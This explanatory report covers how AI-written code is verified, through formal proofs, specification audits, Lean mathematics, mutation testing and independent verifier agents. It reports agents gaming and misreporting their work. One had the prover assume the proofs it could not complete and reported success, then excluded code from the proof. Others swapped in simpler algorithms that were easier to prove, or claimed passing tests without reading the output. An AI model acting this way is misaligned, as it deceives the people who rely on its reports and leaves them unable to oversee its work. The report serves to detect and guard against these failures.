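A program free of run-time errors never reads outside an array, overflows a number or uses a variable before it has a value. It can still compute the wrong answer, as two of the agents' programs did.

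One of them was the SSH program. SSH derives its encryption keys by joining four values and hashing the result. They are a shared secret (K), a hash of the opening exchange (H), a letter that identifies the key (X) and a session identifier. The agent put two of them in the wrong order:

```
Standard:  HASH(K || H || X || session_id)
Agent:     HASH(K || X || H || session_id)
```

GNATprove proved every obligation, because no contract specified the order. Philipp then tested the program against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The opening handshake appeared to work because it depends on H, not the derived keys, but the first encrypted packet did not decrypt correctly. A test between two copies of the agent's program would probably have passed, since both would have derived the same wrong keys.

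The other faulty program was for FrodoKEM, a method of agreeing on a secret key that is designed to resist quantum computers. One step encodes a message as a list of numbers, and how many bits go in each number depends on the parameter set. The agent's encoder always used two bits, which is correct only for the smallest parameter set.

The encoder passed its proofs. It also passed the smallest set's *known-answer tests*, which compare a program's output with published correct results, but the tests for the larger sets exposed the fault. Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. But the proofs for FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors, so the specification may have left out what the encoder should return.

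A program can also give the right answer every time and still leak a secret. If it compares a guess with a secret code one digit at a time and stops at the first difference, an attacker can time the replies to work out how many digits were right. A proof about the program's answers can't detect this leak, so Philipp used two tools that look for timing differences, and the agent had to keep working if a check failed. He describes these results as "validated", not "proven".

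In one case, an agent could not discharge some obligations for another encryption scheme, so it had the prover assume them and reported success. After a human reviewer noticed, Philipp banned this use of assumptions, but the agent later excluded many pieces of code from the proof instead. Some exclusions are legitimate, such as those for code that handles network connections, so Philipp couldn't ban them all and relied on written rules and human review. Anyone reading a proof report therefore needs to know what the proof assumes and which code it leaves out, as well as how many obligations the prover discharged.

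Proof took much less human effort than usual. FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold reduction in effort, but this is a single comparison. If proofs come to require this little effort, people may spend more of their time comparing specifications with the standards behind them. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish specifications in a form that provers can read. With such a specification, GNATprove could have reported the swapped SSH values as a proof obligation it couldn't discharge.

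### Auditing the specification

An AI can do part of this comparison. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI audit programs, specifications and proofs for the 164 Python tasks in the HumanEval benchmark. They used K, a system for writing down the rules of a programming language and proving claims about programs from those rules.

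The rules a proof uses to describe Python can be wrong. An early version of the rules gave 1 as the remainder when 7 is divided by −3, but Python gives −2. A proof that relied on that rule would have been about a language slightly different from Python.

For each task, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program, a specification and a proof. A fresh session of a model from the same family then audited all three. It checked whether the specification covered the intended inputs and behaviour, whether the formal version of the program matched the Python source, and whether any rules the agent had added to help the proof were justified. Each audit ended in a verdict of pass, concerns or fail.

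An intermediate audit passed 97 packages and raised concerns about the other 67. After more work, the final audit passed 162. The remaining two had proofs that K accepted but specifications with gaps:

- One program was supposed to find a number's largest prime factor. The proof showed that the program computed a certain mathematical function, but nobody had proved that this function gives the largest prime factor. The repair added a Lean proof that it does.
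- The other program split text at whitespace. Its specification recognised only 4 of the 29 characters that Python treats as whitespace. The repaired version recognises all 29, and a separate check compared it with Python on all 1,114,112 possible character codes.

After these repairs, all 164 packages had passed an AI audit, but this doesn't establish that all 164 specifications are adequate. The auditor and the agent came from the same model family and may misread a task in the same way. People and agents had also revised packages in response to audits, so a later pass is weaker evidence, just as passing tests are weaker evidence when an agent has edited its code until they pass.

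Zhai and colleagues therefore tested the auditor on 12 pairs of packages, each with a sound version and one with a deliberate defect. K accepted the proofs in all 24. The defects were of four kinds, with three examples of each:

- The specification required too little of the result.
- An added rule replaced part of the program's execution without justification.
- The proof was about a program that differed from the Python source.
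- The rules for the language were wrong.

In one defective package, the proof succeeded because an added rule skipped an incorrect piece of the program and supplied the answer the specification required.

The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, saw one package at a time and didn't know which ones had defects. It accepted all 12 sound packages and found 10 of the 12 defects on the first try. The other two audits ended without a verdict because the provider's service was overloaded, and it found both defects on a second try. With only 12 defects tested, its true detection rate could be as low as about 76%. The defects were also artificial, and the researchers had chosen tasks that were easy to inspect.

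In a less artificial case, an agent wrote a specification for a function that transfers digital tokens between blockchain accounts. The proof succeeded, and both an AI audit and a separate judge approved the result. But a comparison with a reference specification showed that the proof covered only transfers that start with an empty event log.

Automatic checks can find some gaps without an AI's judgement. In another experiment, agents wrote specifications for programs in a language that swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that a minus sign meant addition. One program used a loop to add the whole numbers from 1 to N. A specification that covers only values of N below 1 is easy to prove, because the loop never runs. Zhai and colleagues used an automatic check that compared each specification with a list of inputs it had to cover. The check rejected this specification because it left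 out N = 1.

In this language, 31 of 124 attempts left out required inputs, compared with 26 of 124 when agents had guidance based on earlier failures. The check is reliable for the inputs on its list, but a specification could still leave out inputs that aren't listed.

Specifications written or reviewed by people can be wrong too. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) assembled 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in Lean. People reviewed each specification, but several errors still got through. To help find them, the researchers let agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that several specifications contradicted one another. Lean can check such a proof, so people don't have to trust the agent's claim.

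This method finds impossible requirements but not missing ones. A program can easily satisfy the sorting theorem that allows an empty list, so no agent could prove that theorem impossible. Ye and colleagues also found five cases in which an agent had replaced a project's algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct. The new programs were less efficient, but they met every specification because none ruled that out.

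### Lean proofs of new mathematics

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

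OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the release, said many of the proofs came with Lean versions. About 45% of the manuscripts had some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones had none, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. Xena is a project for mathematicians who use Lean. Lean had never checked the faulty argument, so the error doesn't count against it.

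Readers of the other manuscripts still have to compare the theorem in the Lean code with the theorem in the paper. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Lean's check covers that substantial result, but a reader who sees only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think that Lean had checked the whole conjecture.

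Even a short formal statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed because it checks only a statement's grammar and types, not its truth.

Anyone trying to prove the theorem would discover this mistake, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If the Lean version wrongly required a, b and c to be odd, for example, the proof would take one line, because aⁿ + bⁿ would be even and cⁿ would be odd. The proof would be valid and Lean would accept it, but it wouldn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

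Some statements are too long to check at a glance because they depend on definitions that Lean's main library, Mathlib, doesn't have yet. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Mathematicians use these groups to describe symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what Axiom's version means. Xena's post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

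The post argues that Axiom's success in proving the theorem is the best evidence that Axiom stated it correctly. If a wrong definition had left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would have rejected any proof. But Lean could still have accepted a proof if an error had added an extra group, because the list would still contain every finite simple group, and a theorem that required only this would still be true.

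Readers also need to know that someone has run the check. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked the post's author to look at it. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled. Most proofs are far smaller, and readers can check them on an ordinary computer. But Xena reports that, for many of OpenAI's manuscripts, nobody had worked through all these questions by mid-November, although the post's author had no reason to expect failures.

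## Planted faults, independent testers and assurance reports

Most programs have tests but no proof of correctness. A developer can find out how much those tests would catch by deliberately putting faults into the program and seeing whether any test fails, a method called *mutation testing*.

### Mutation testing step by step

Suppose a shop charges 5 for shipping, and nothing on orders of 100 or more:

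```
def shipping(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The shop has two tests. One checks that an order of 50 costs 5 to ship, and the other checks that an order of 150 ships free. Both pass, and together they run every line and both branches, so coverage is 100%.

A mutation testing tool makes copies of the program with one small change in each, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests *kill* a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. Otherwise the mutant *survives*. The table shows what four mutants would charge, with a third order that the shop's tests don't try:

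| Version | Order of 50 | Order of 150 | Order of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| `total > 100` instead of `total >= 100` | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| `total < 100` instead of `total >= 100` | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| `return 1` instead of `return 0` | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| `return 0` instead of `return 5` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shop's two tests kill the last three mutants. The first mutant survives because it differs from the original only for an order of exactly 100, so a test with an order of 100 kills it.

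Some mutants can't be killed because they behave exactly like the original. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, give the example of a loop that counts up from zero in steps of one and stops when the counter equals 10. A mutant that stops when the counter is *at least* 10 does the same thing. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill, excluding these *equivalent mutants*, so the third test raises the shop's score from 3/4 to 4/4.

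A perfect score covers only the faults the tool planted. If the shop's limit were 60 instead of 100, all three tests would still pass. The method also assumes the original program is correct. Suppose the programmer had misread the rule and written `total > 100`. The surviving mutant would again show that no test covers an order of 100, but someone who copied the expected fee from the program would write a test that requires a fee of 5, and that test would fail when the bug was fixed.

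Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing. With 2,000 mutants and a test suite that runs for one minute, running every test on every mutant takes 33 hours. People then have to examine the surviving mutants, since no general procedure can recognise every equivalent mutant. The effort can be worthwhile. In *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports that coverage measurements missed a serious vulnerability in the Arkis protocol that would have let attackers drain funds, and that mutation testing exposed it.

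### Coverage and fault detection

Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutants to test whether higher coverage means better fault detection. They built 31,000 test suites from random subsets of the developers' tests for five large Java programs, then measured each suite's coverage and how many mutants it killed.

Suites with higher coverage generally killed more mutants, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants killed was low to moderate, and it varied between programs. For Joda Time, a library for dates, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero when suite size was held constant. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 on one of the study's two measures. Stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative than simple ones.

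Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that coverage is useful for finding code that no test runs, but is a poor target. Larger suites did catch more faults, so adding tests to raise coverage isn't necessarily a waste of a developer's time. The researchers also had to count every mutant that a program's full test suite missed as equivalent to the original program. These made up as much as 35% of the mutants in one program, and some of them probably revealed real gaps in the tests.

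Rahman and colleagues, who reversed branch decisions in eleven Java projects, separated the effect of checking from that of coverage more directly by switching off assertions at random. The tests still ran the same code but checked fewer of the results. In Commons CLI, a library for command-line programs, the full suite caught 90.6% of a separate set of planted faults. With all assertions off, coverage was identical but the suite caught 48.6%, mostly faults that made the program crash.

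High coverage of a single method can mislead in the same way. The tests covered every branch of 2,609 methods, but in a third of these, Rahman and colleagues could reverse at least one branch decision without making any test fail. For example, one method in Commons CLI builds a text description of a command-line option. The tests ran all eight of its branch outcomes but checked only that the text existed and began with a certain phrase, so seven of the eight could change unnoticed. Of the 12,822 surviving mutants in these projects, 53% never altered the program's path on any input the tests used, so only a new input could have caught them.

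AI-written tests add a complication because the AI usually works from the code it is testing. For *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) collected about 101,000 tests that 11 language models had written for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Each model wrote tests once from the corrected code and once from the buggy code.

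When the models saw correct code, models whose tests had higher branch coverage also caught more of the real bugs (a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model settings). Mutation score was an equally good predictor. Both measures were poor at distinguishing between test suites written by the same model. When the models saw buggy code, coverage was only weakly related to whether the tests exposed the bug. Mutation testing doesn't apply there because it starts from passing tests, which excludes those that found the bug.

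One of the methods compares two pieces of text. The buggy version wrongly reports that "abc" differs from the same letters stored in another type of object. A model that saw the correct version wrote a test to check that the two are equal, but when it saw the buggy version, it wrote one to check that they are *not* equal. The second test runs the faulty line and passes, and it would fail if the bug were fixed.

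### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

A mutation score is useful only if tests that catch planted faults also catch real ones. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared planted faults, called mutants, with 357 real bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source programs. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more of the real bugs, and differences in code coverage did not fully explain this.

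Real faults can be harder to catch than planted ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark, had twelve AI models review hardware designs. Some designs had bugs that a language model had written by mistake, and others were mutants, versions of the same designs with planted faults. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 mutants. A mutant may stand out because one symbol is wrong, whereas code containing an AI's accidental bug may look right throughout. This difference may not apply to tests that run the code, because they aren't affected by how it looks.

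*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that standard mutants may also include too many simple slips in arithmetic or logic and too few faults in a program's overall method. A suite with a high mutation score may therefore be poor at catching a wrong algorithm, even if it catches typing errors well.

### Planted faults at Google and Meta

Google runs about 500 million tests a day, so it can't rerun its tests on every possible mutant. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that mutates only the lines of a proposed change that a test already runs. It plants at most one fault per line and skips code such as logging statements, where a surviving mutant rarely matters. Developers and reviewers see up to seven surviving mutants per file, next to the code. They don't see a mutation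 score, which *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) describes as too abstract to guide a developer towards a missing test.

In six years the system generated almost 15 million mutants. Developers who saw surviving mutants typically edited one more block of test code before their change was accepted, while those who saw only coverage typically edited none. Files whose developers had seen more mutants also received more tests, and a smaller share of new mutants survived in them. Projects chose whether to join, so other differences between them may explain part of these results, although Petrović and colleagues ruled out several alternative explanations. They also examined past high-priority bugs and found evidence that the system would have shown a relevant surviving mutant when the bug entered the code.

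Meta plants fewer faults and aims them at a particular concern, such as privacy. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes its tool, ACH. A language model reads about an earlier privacy bug and plants a similar one in another part of the code. If the existing tests miss it, ACH prompts the model to judge whether the altered code behaves differently from the original. ACH then prompts the model to write a test that passes on the original code and fails on the altered code, and runs the test to confirm this.

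ACH processed 10,795 classes (units of code) and produced 571 tests. Of these, 277 ran no lines that existing tests had missed, so a tool that kept tests only if they raised coverage would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed in two trials, but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. Foster and colleagues did not measure whether the tests later stopped any real privacy bugs.

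### A contract, a verifier and a report

In these systems the developer still decides which tests are enough. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose taking that decision away from whoever wrote the program. In their framework, one AI agent, the *builder*, writes the program, and another, the *verifier*, looks for evidence that the program is right or wrong. A person decides what evidence is necessary and whether to release the program.

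The work begins with a *verification contract*, which the person approves before any code exists. It adds to the specification what must be demonstrated before the program is accepted. In one example, an online document store must let users read only their own documents. The contract restates this requirement as claims that a test could refute, such as that no request by one user ever returns another user's document, whether through search, a list or an export. It then lists the evidence needed for each claim, such as tests that kill every mutant of the permission-checking code. It also includes an open question, whether an administrator may read everything.

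The verifier first writes tests from the specification and the names of the functions it can call, without seeing the program. This prevents it from copying the builder's reading of the specification the way the AI did with the buggy text comparison. Once these tests are final, the verifier may read the program and add more, including tests for surviving mutants.

When a test fails, the builder receives a counterexample, which consists of the input, what the program did and the claim it broke. It doesn't receive a suggested repair or the test itself, so it can't fit its program to the test. The verifier never repairs the program, because it would then be judging its own work.

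The person finally gets an assurance report with a status for each requirement. In Sion and April's example, the document store meets the rule about reading documents, and no mutant survived. The program violates a rule about payments because it recorded a payment twice after the payment timed out and was sent again. The report also states that nobody verified what happens when several servers process retries at once, and it recommends blocking the release. From the report, the person can see which risk would remain if they released the program anyway, which a count of passing tests wouldn't show.

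### What the study tested

Sion and April wrote this contract and report as illustrations. Neither came from their study, in which the verifiers received the specification directly. The study tested the narrower question of whether a separate verifier writes tests that catch more faults than the builder's own tests.

The study used three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. Sion and April wrote the first, and two AI models that took no other part in the study wrote the others. Each service had a specification of ten requirements, a correct reference program, and between 14 and 17 planted faults, 46 in all. Every planted fault passed the few tests the builder could see but failed a hidden suite.

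The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, built each service five times, and all 15 programs passed every visible and hidden test. The builder had therefore made no known errors, so the planted faults measured only how good each set of tests was. A gap in a test suite matters even when the program is correct, because a later change could break something the tests don't cover.

The same model then served as verifier in a fresh conversation, and GPT-5.5 did the job separately for comparison. The table shows the average share of planted faults that each set of tests detected:

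| Author of the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Verifier, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Verifier, specification and code together | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Verifier, specification first, then code | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, specification first, then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

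For the main comparison, Sion and April looked at whose tests detected each fault more often. The verifier that saw the specification before the code did better on 11 faults, the builder on one, and they tied on 34. If neither had an advantage, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be 0.6% (p = 0.006, corrected for testing two hypotheses).

The faults that the builder's tests missed were mostly in interactions it had programmed correctly but never tested. In the payment service, each payment carries a key so that the system can recognise a retry. The key has to belong to the user, because if it belongs to the login session, someone who logs in again and retries can pay twice. The builder got this right every time, but none of its tests would have detected the mistake. The same was true of a similar rule about moving through long lists. The verifier caught these two faults in 6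 of 10 opportunities.

Part of the gain may come from extra work rather than independence. The verifier used about 126,000 tokens (units of text) per service on top of the builder's work. It also received surviving mutants (planted faults that tests had missed) to write tests for. The study had no condition in which the builder spent the same effort on more tests.

Using a verifier from another provider did not improve fault detection. GPT-5.5 detected 13 faults less often than the verifier from the builder's own model family did, and none more often. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been worse at this task.

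Writing tests from the specification also exposed vague points in it. Verifiers that began this way raised at least one open question in 91% of runs, such as whether ignoring case applies to letters outside the English alphabet. The builder never raised any of the five points that Sion and April had left open on purpose. None of the agents asked whether an administrator may read every document, which was the question in the example contract.

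The two-stage verifier's tests would have been hard to use as a release gate, because blocking a release on any single failure would have stopped 14 of the 15 correct programs. Most of these failures came from the researchers' own software, which ran certain tests without the inputs they needed, so 282 tests failed on every program. A builder exposed the fault by rejecting the resulting counterexamples and explaining why.

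With that fault repaired, the tests still blocked 8 of the 15 programs, although only 0.7% of the tests were wrong. Even a small error rate can block many programs when every test has to pass. If each of 100 tests has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 50%. A person who can see which tests the builder disputes can resolve such cases. Because all 15 programs were correct, the study could not show how often the process would stop a faulty one.

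### Why separate work can share errors

Independent testers are most valuable if they make different mistakes from the builder. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programmers working separately make unrelated mistakes. Engineers had proposed protecting critical systems by having several teams write the same program and using the answer that most versions gave. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, two versions will rarely fail on the same input, and the majority will almost always be right.

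Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss it with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

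Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault involved students from both universities. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at the second point is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers.

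The programmers had not copied each other, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people tend to make the same mistakes there. Testing also removes obvious mistakes more easily, so the ones that remain may be more alike. The experiment covered only one problem, and the programs were short. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting protects less than is usually calculated, not that it is useless.

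The question has become practical again because AI has made extra versions cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. A verifier in a fresh conversation can share the builder's errors in the same way, especially if it is the same model. A different model might avoid some of them. Sion and April's result is not evidence against this, because their builder never misread the specification, so GPT-5.5 had no misreading to catch.

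### Seeing a test fail first

A developer who can't run full mutation testing can still check a test against a single fault. Before fixing a bug, the developer writes a test for it and confirms that the test fails on the unfixed code. For code that already works, *Your AI Writes Tests That Can Never Fail*, a programmer's blog post, recommends having the agent break the line being tested, confirm that the test fails, and restore the line. A test that passes despite the fault has to be rewritten.

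This exposes tests that can't fail, like the date-formatting test that would have passed before the repair. It also works for other checks. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a program that scanned files for violations before each commit. When the only file was one it skipped, it examined nothing, so it found no violations and reported a pass. Its author had read the code several times without noticing the fault, and found it by running the program. Giving the program a file with a known violation would have been enough to reveal the fault.

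But a test can fail for the wrong reason. If it calls a function that doesn't exist yet, it fails, and once an agent adds the function, the test may pass no matter what the function returns. Someone has to read the error message to see whether the bug caused the failure. A test can also fail and pass when it should and still be too weak, as Django's flush test was with Qwen's patch, or contain the same misreading as the code.

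Xu and Wu's replays showed how often agents' checks fail to distinguish repaired code from broken code. They did not show whether agents make fewer mistakes under a rule that they must see a test fail first. Meta's ACH applies this rule to every test it writes, but Foster and colleagues did not compare it with a version without the rule.

### Asking for the recorded output

Another low-effort practice is to require an agent to show the command it ran and the output, not just report that the tests passed. *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact* (Holloran, 2026) describes five months of running coding agents on several projects. Two agents made the same change on the same day and reported passing tests, but both changes failed within minutes in the automated build on the project's server. One agent, by its own account, had read only the end of the output.

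Holloran now requires agents to run the same commands as the server and to paste the test runner's summary line, such as "Tests 3933 passed (3933)". An agent has to find the real result to copy it, and Holloran can compare it with the server's record in seconds. This exposes careless summaries and missing runs. An agent could still invent a line, so a record the software saves automatically is stronger evidence than one the agent types.

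An accurate record can still come from the wrong check. Most of Holloran's false passes came from agents that had really run their checks, but not with the same checks or software as the server. In one batch, two of seven changes failed because the agents had run the ordinary linter and the server ran a stricter one. In another case, a test passed on Holloran's computer but failed on the server, which used a newer version of the software that runs JavaScript. A pass can also become out of date. One change passed a security check at 03:13 and failed it at 03:20 because someone had published a warning about a package in those seven minutes.

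Readers can also misinterpret a genuine record. In Gao's experiment, the models reached the right verdicts but got facts about the run wrong. Holloran's account is one developer's experience, with no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many false reports the practice prevents.

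## Interfaces that show people how much was tested

The assurance report that Sion and April propose reaches a person once the program is finished. An interface can give similar information while the person is still working on the program, by showing which parts nobody has tested. In the late 1990s, Gregg Rothermel, Margaret Burnett and colleagues at Oregon State University began developing such an interface for spreadsheets, called "What You See Is What You Test".

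Spreadsheets are programs, but many people who write them have never learned to test a program. In *Testing Homogeneous Spreadsheet Grids*, Burnett, Sheretov and colleagues cite audits that found faults in 20% to 90% of the spreadsheets examined. They also describe an experiment in which people were "quite confident" in their spreadsheets, although 44% contained faults.

### Colouring the tested formulas

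A spreadsheet shows the results of its formulas, but it doesn't show which results anyone has checked. Researchers used Forms/3, a research spreadsheet, to build a method that does. Every cell with a formula starts with a red border. When a user sees a correct value, they click a box in the corner of the cell, and a checkmark appears. The system works out which parts of which formulas produced that value, then changes the borders of that cell and the cells that feed it from red through purple towards blue.

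The colours show how many of the links between cells have been tested. A link runs from a place where one cell gets its value to a place where another cell's formula uses that value, and the two outcomes of an IF condition count separately. A link is tested once it has helped to produce a value that the user approved. A cell's border is fully blue when every link into the cell has been tested.

For example, the shop from the previous section could calculate its bills with three cells:

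| Cell | Content |
|---|---|
| `total` | 50 |
| `shipping` | `IF(total >= 100, 0, 5)` |
| `bill` | `total + shipping` |

This sheet has five links. Two lead into `shipping`, because its condition uses `total` and can be true or false. Three lead into `bill`, one from `total` and one from each of the two branches that can set `shipping`.

With an order of 50, the bill is 55, and the user approves it. This tests the false outcome of the condition, the link from `total` to `bill`, and the link from the branch that returns 5. Both borders turn purple, because nobody has approved a bill with free shipping. When the user enters an order of 150, the checkmark changes to a question mark, since the cell no longer holds the approved value. The user then approves the new bill as well:

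| Value approved | Links tested into `shipping` | Links tested into `bill` | Borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55, for an order of 50 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | Purple |
| 150, for an order of 150 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | Blue |

If the user later edits the shipping formula, the affected borders turn back towards red, because passes based on the old formula no longer count.

Finding an input that reaches an untested branch can be hard in a large spreadsheet. Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues (2006), in *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology*, call this a significant impediment and describe how to generate the inputs automatically. Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering*, a summary of the group's studies, reports a small trial in which six people had a feature called "Help Me Test" and six did not. Those who had it did much better on a maintenance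 task. They tried their own values first and used the feature when they got stuck.

### What the experiments found

Karen Rothermel led a controlled experiment on the method in 1999. People who used the coloured borders tested more thoroughly and efficiently than people without them, even though nobody had taught them the theory behind the colours. They were also significantly less overconfident, which may partly explain why they tested more, since a red border gives people a reason to keep going.

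As expected, people cover more links when the screen shows them which links are left. Burnett and colleagues report that in another of the group's experiments people also removed more faults, which matters more. Sets of tests that covered every link frequently caught significantly more faults than random sets.

In all these experiments, people used an unfamiliar prototype and did not create their own spreadsheets. *An empirical evaluation of a testing and debugging methodology for Excel* (2006) reports an experiment in which participants created their own spreadsheets in Excel, a familiar program. The method significantly reduced the effort of creating a spreadsheet, and the participants liked it, but their spreadsheets were no more correct. One possible reason is that people who misunderstand a task when they write a formula will also approve values that fit their misunderstanding.

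### A blue sheet can still be wrong

People may come to trust the colour in such a display instead of checking the work. Suppose the shop's formula used `total > 100` instead of `total >= 100`. Orders of 50 and 150 would still be billed correctly, the user would approve both, and every border would turn blue. But a customer who spent exactly 100 would be wrongly charged for shipping. The colour shows that each link has contributed to an approved value, which is a kind of coverage, and like other kinds it can be complete while an error remains.

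Users also approve values that are wrong. The method relies on the user to judge whether a value is correct, so a mistaken approval turns borders blue just as a correct one does. In *Strategies and Behaviors of End-User Programmers with Interactive Fault Localization* (Prabhakararao, Cook and colleagues, 2003), ten business students debugged two spreadsheets, each with five planted faults. Five of the students could also mark a wrong value with an X. The system then shaded the cells that might have caused the error, with the most likely ones darkest.

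These five students approved 241 values, 11 of which were wrong, but never marked a correct value with an X. They often approved values they were unsure about. One approved a cell "because I think that one's right for now". Prabhakararao and colleagues suggest that people may hesitate to contradict a computer's calculation unless they are certain.

Only 4 of the 11 mistaken approvals distorted the shading, but those 4 hindered three of the five students. One student approved a wrong value for a weighted midterm score, later noticed that the total was wrong, and marked it with an X. Because of the earlier approval, the faulty midterm cell had the same pale shade as the correct cells around it, when it would otherwise have been one of the two darkest on the sheet. The student took more than six minutes to find the fault.

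Mistaken approvals were more common in a later study by Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers*. Twenty people without professional or personal programming experience tested two spreadsheets, again with five faults in each:

| Spreadsheet | Approvals that were wrong | Rejections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 9.0% | 6.0% |
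| Payroll | 20.6% | 3.3% |

The pass reliability of an approval was about 91% on the grades sheet and 79% on the harder payroll sheet. It would probably be higher on a spreadsheet with fewer faults.

Even a low error rate matters when someone judges many cells. Hofer and Wotawa point out in *Fault localization in the light of faulty user input* (2015) that a person who misjudges 3% to 5% of values has a 26% to 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten cells. At the payroll sheet's rate, ten approvals would include at least one mistake about 90% of the time, if the mistakes were independent.

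Red borders are more reliable than blue ones. A red border means that nobody has approved a value that depends on the cell's formula, and the system can record this without judging whether any value is correct. A blue border's reliability also depends on whether the user was right to approve the values. The drop in overconfidence in the 1999 experiment suggests that the colours warned people more than they reassured them. But that result is a comparison between groups, so it doesn't show how much someone trusts a sheet that has turned entirely blue.

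A second kind of check, called an assertion, can catch some mistaken approvals. The Oregon State group let spreadsheets include assertions, such as a rule that a percentage must lie between 0 and 100. In a 2002 experiment, all participants had the coloured borders, but only one group also had assertions, written by the researchers. According to Oregon State University, that group was significantly better at fixing bugs. A follow-up study found that users were willing to add assertions themselves. They might benefit less from these, which could contain the same mistakes as their formulas.

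### Runtime values beside AI-written code

In most programming languages, programmers see the values a program computes along the way only if they print them. A *live programming* environment displays these values next to the code and updates them at every edit. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a display helps people judge code written by AI.

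One of their tasks was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, and to choose the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. In the invented text "gcgcaca", the pairs "gc" and "ca" each occur twice, so the right answer is "ca". Suppose an AI's program counts the pairs correctly but returns the first winner it finds. A live display would show something like this:

```
count the pairs       gc: 2, cg: 1, ca: 2, ac: 1
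pick the largest      gc
```

The final answer, "gc", looks reasonable by itself. The line above it shows the tie, so the programmer knows to check how the program handles ties.

The participants were 15 students and two professional engineers. Eight used a Python editor with live values. The other nine used the same editor without live values, and had to press a button to run the code and add print statements to see anything beyond its output. Everyone had ten minutes for each of two tasks and received the same five AI suggestions per task. None of the suggestions for the letter-pair task was correct. Two of the five were correct for the other task, which was to compute statistics from a table with missing values.

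| Result | Live values | No live values |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a wrong program as correct, letter pairs | 0 of 8 | 3 of 9 |
| Ran out of time while judging the suggestions, table | 0 of 8 | 3 of 9 |
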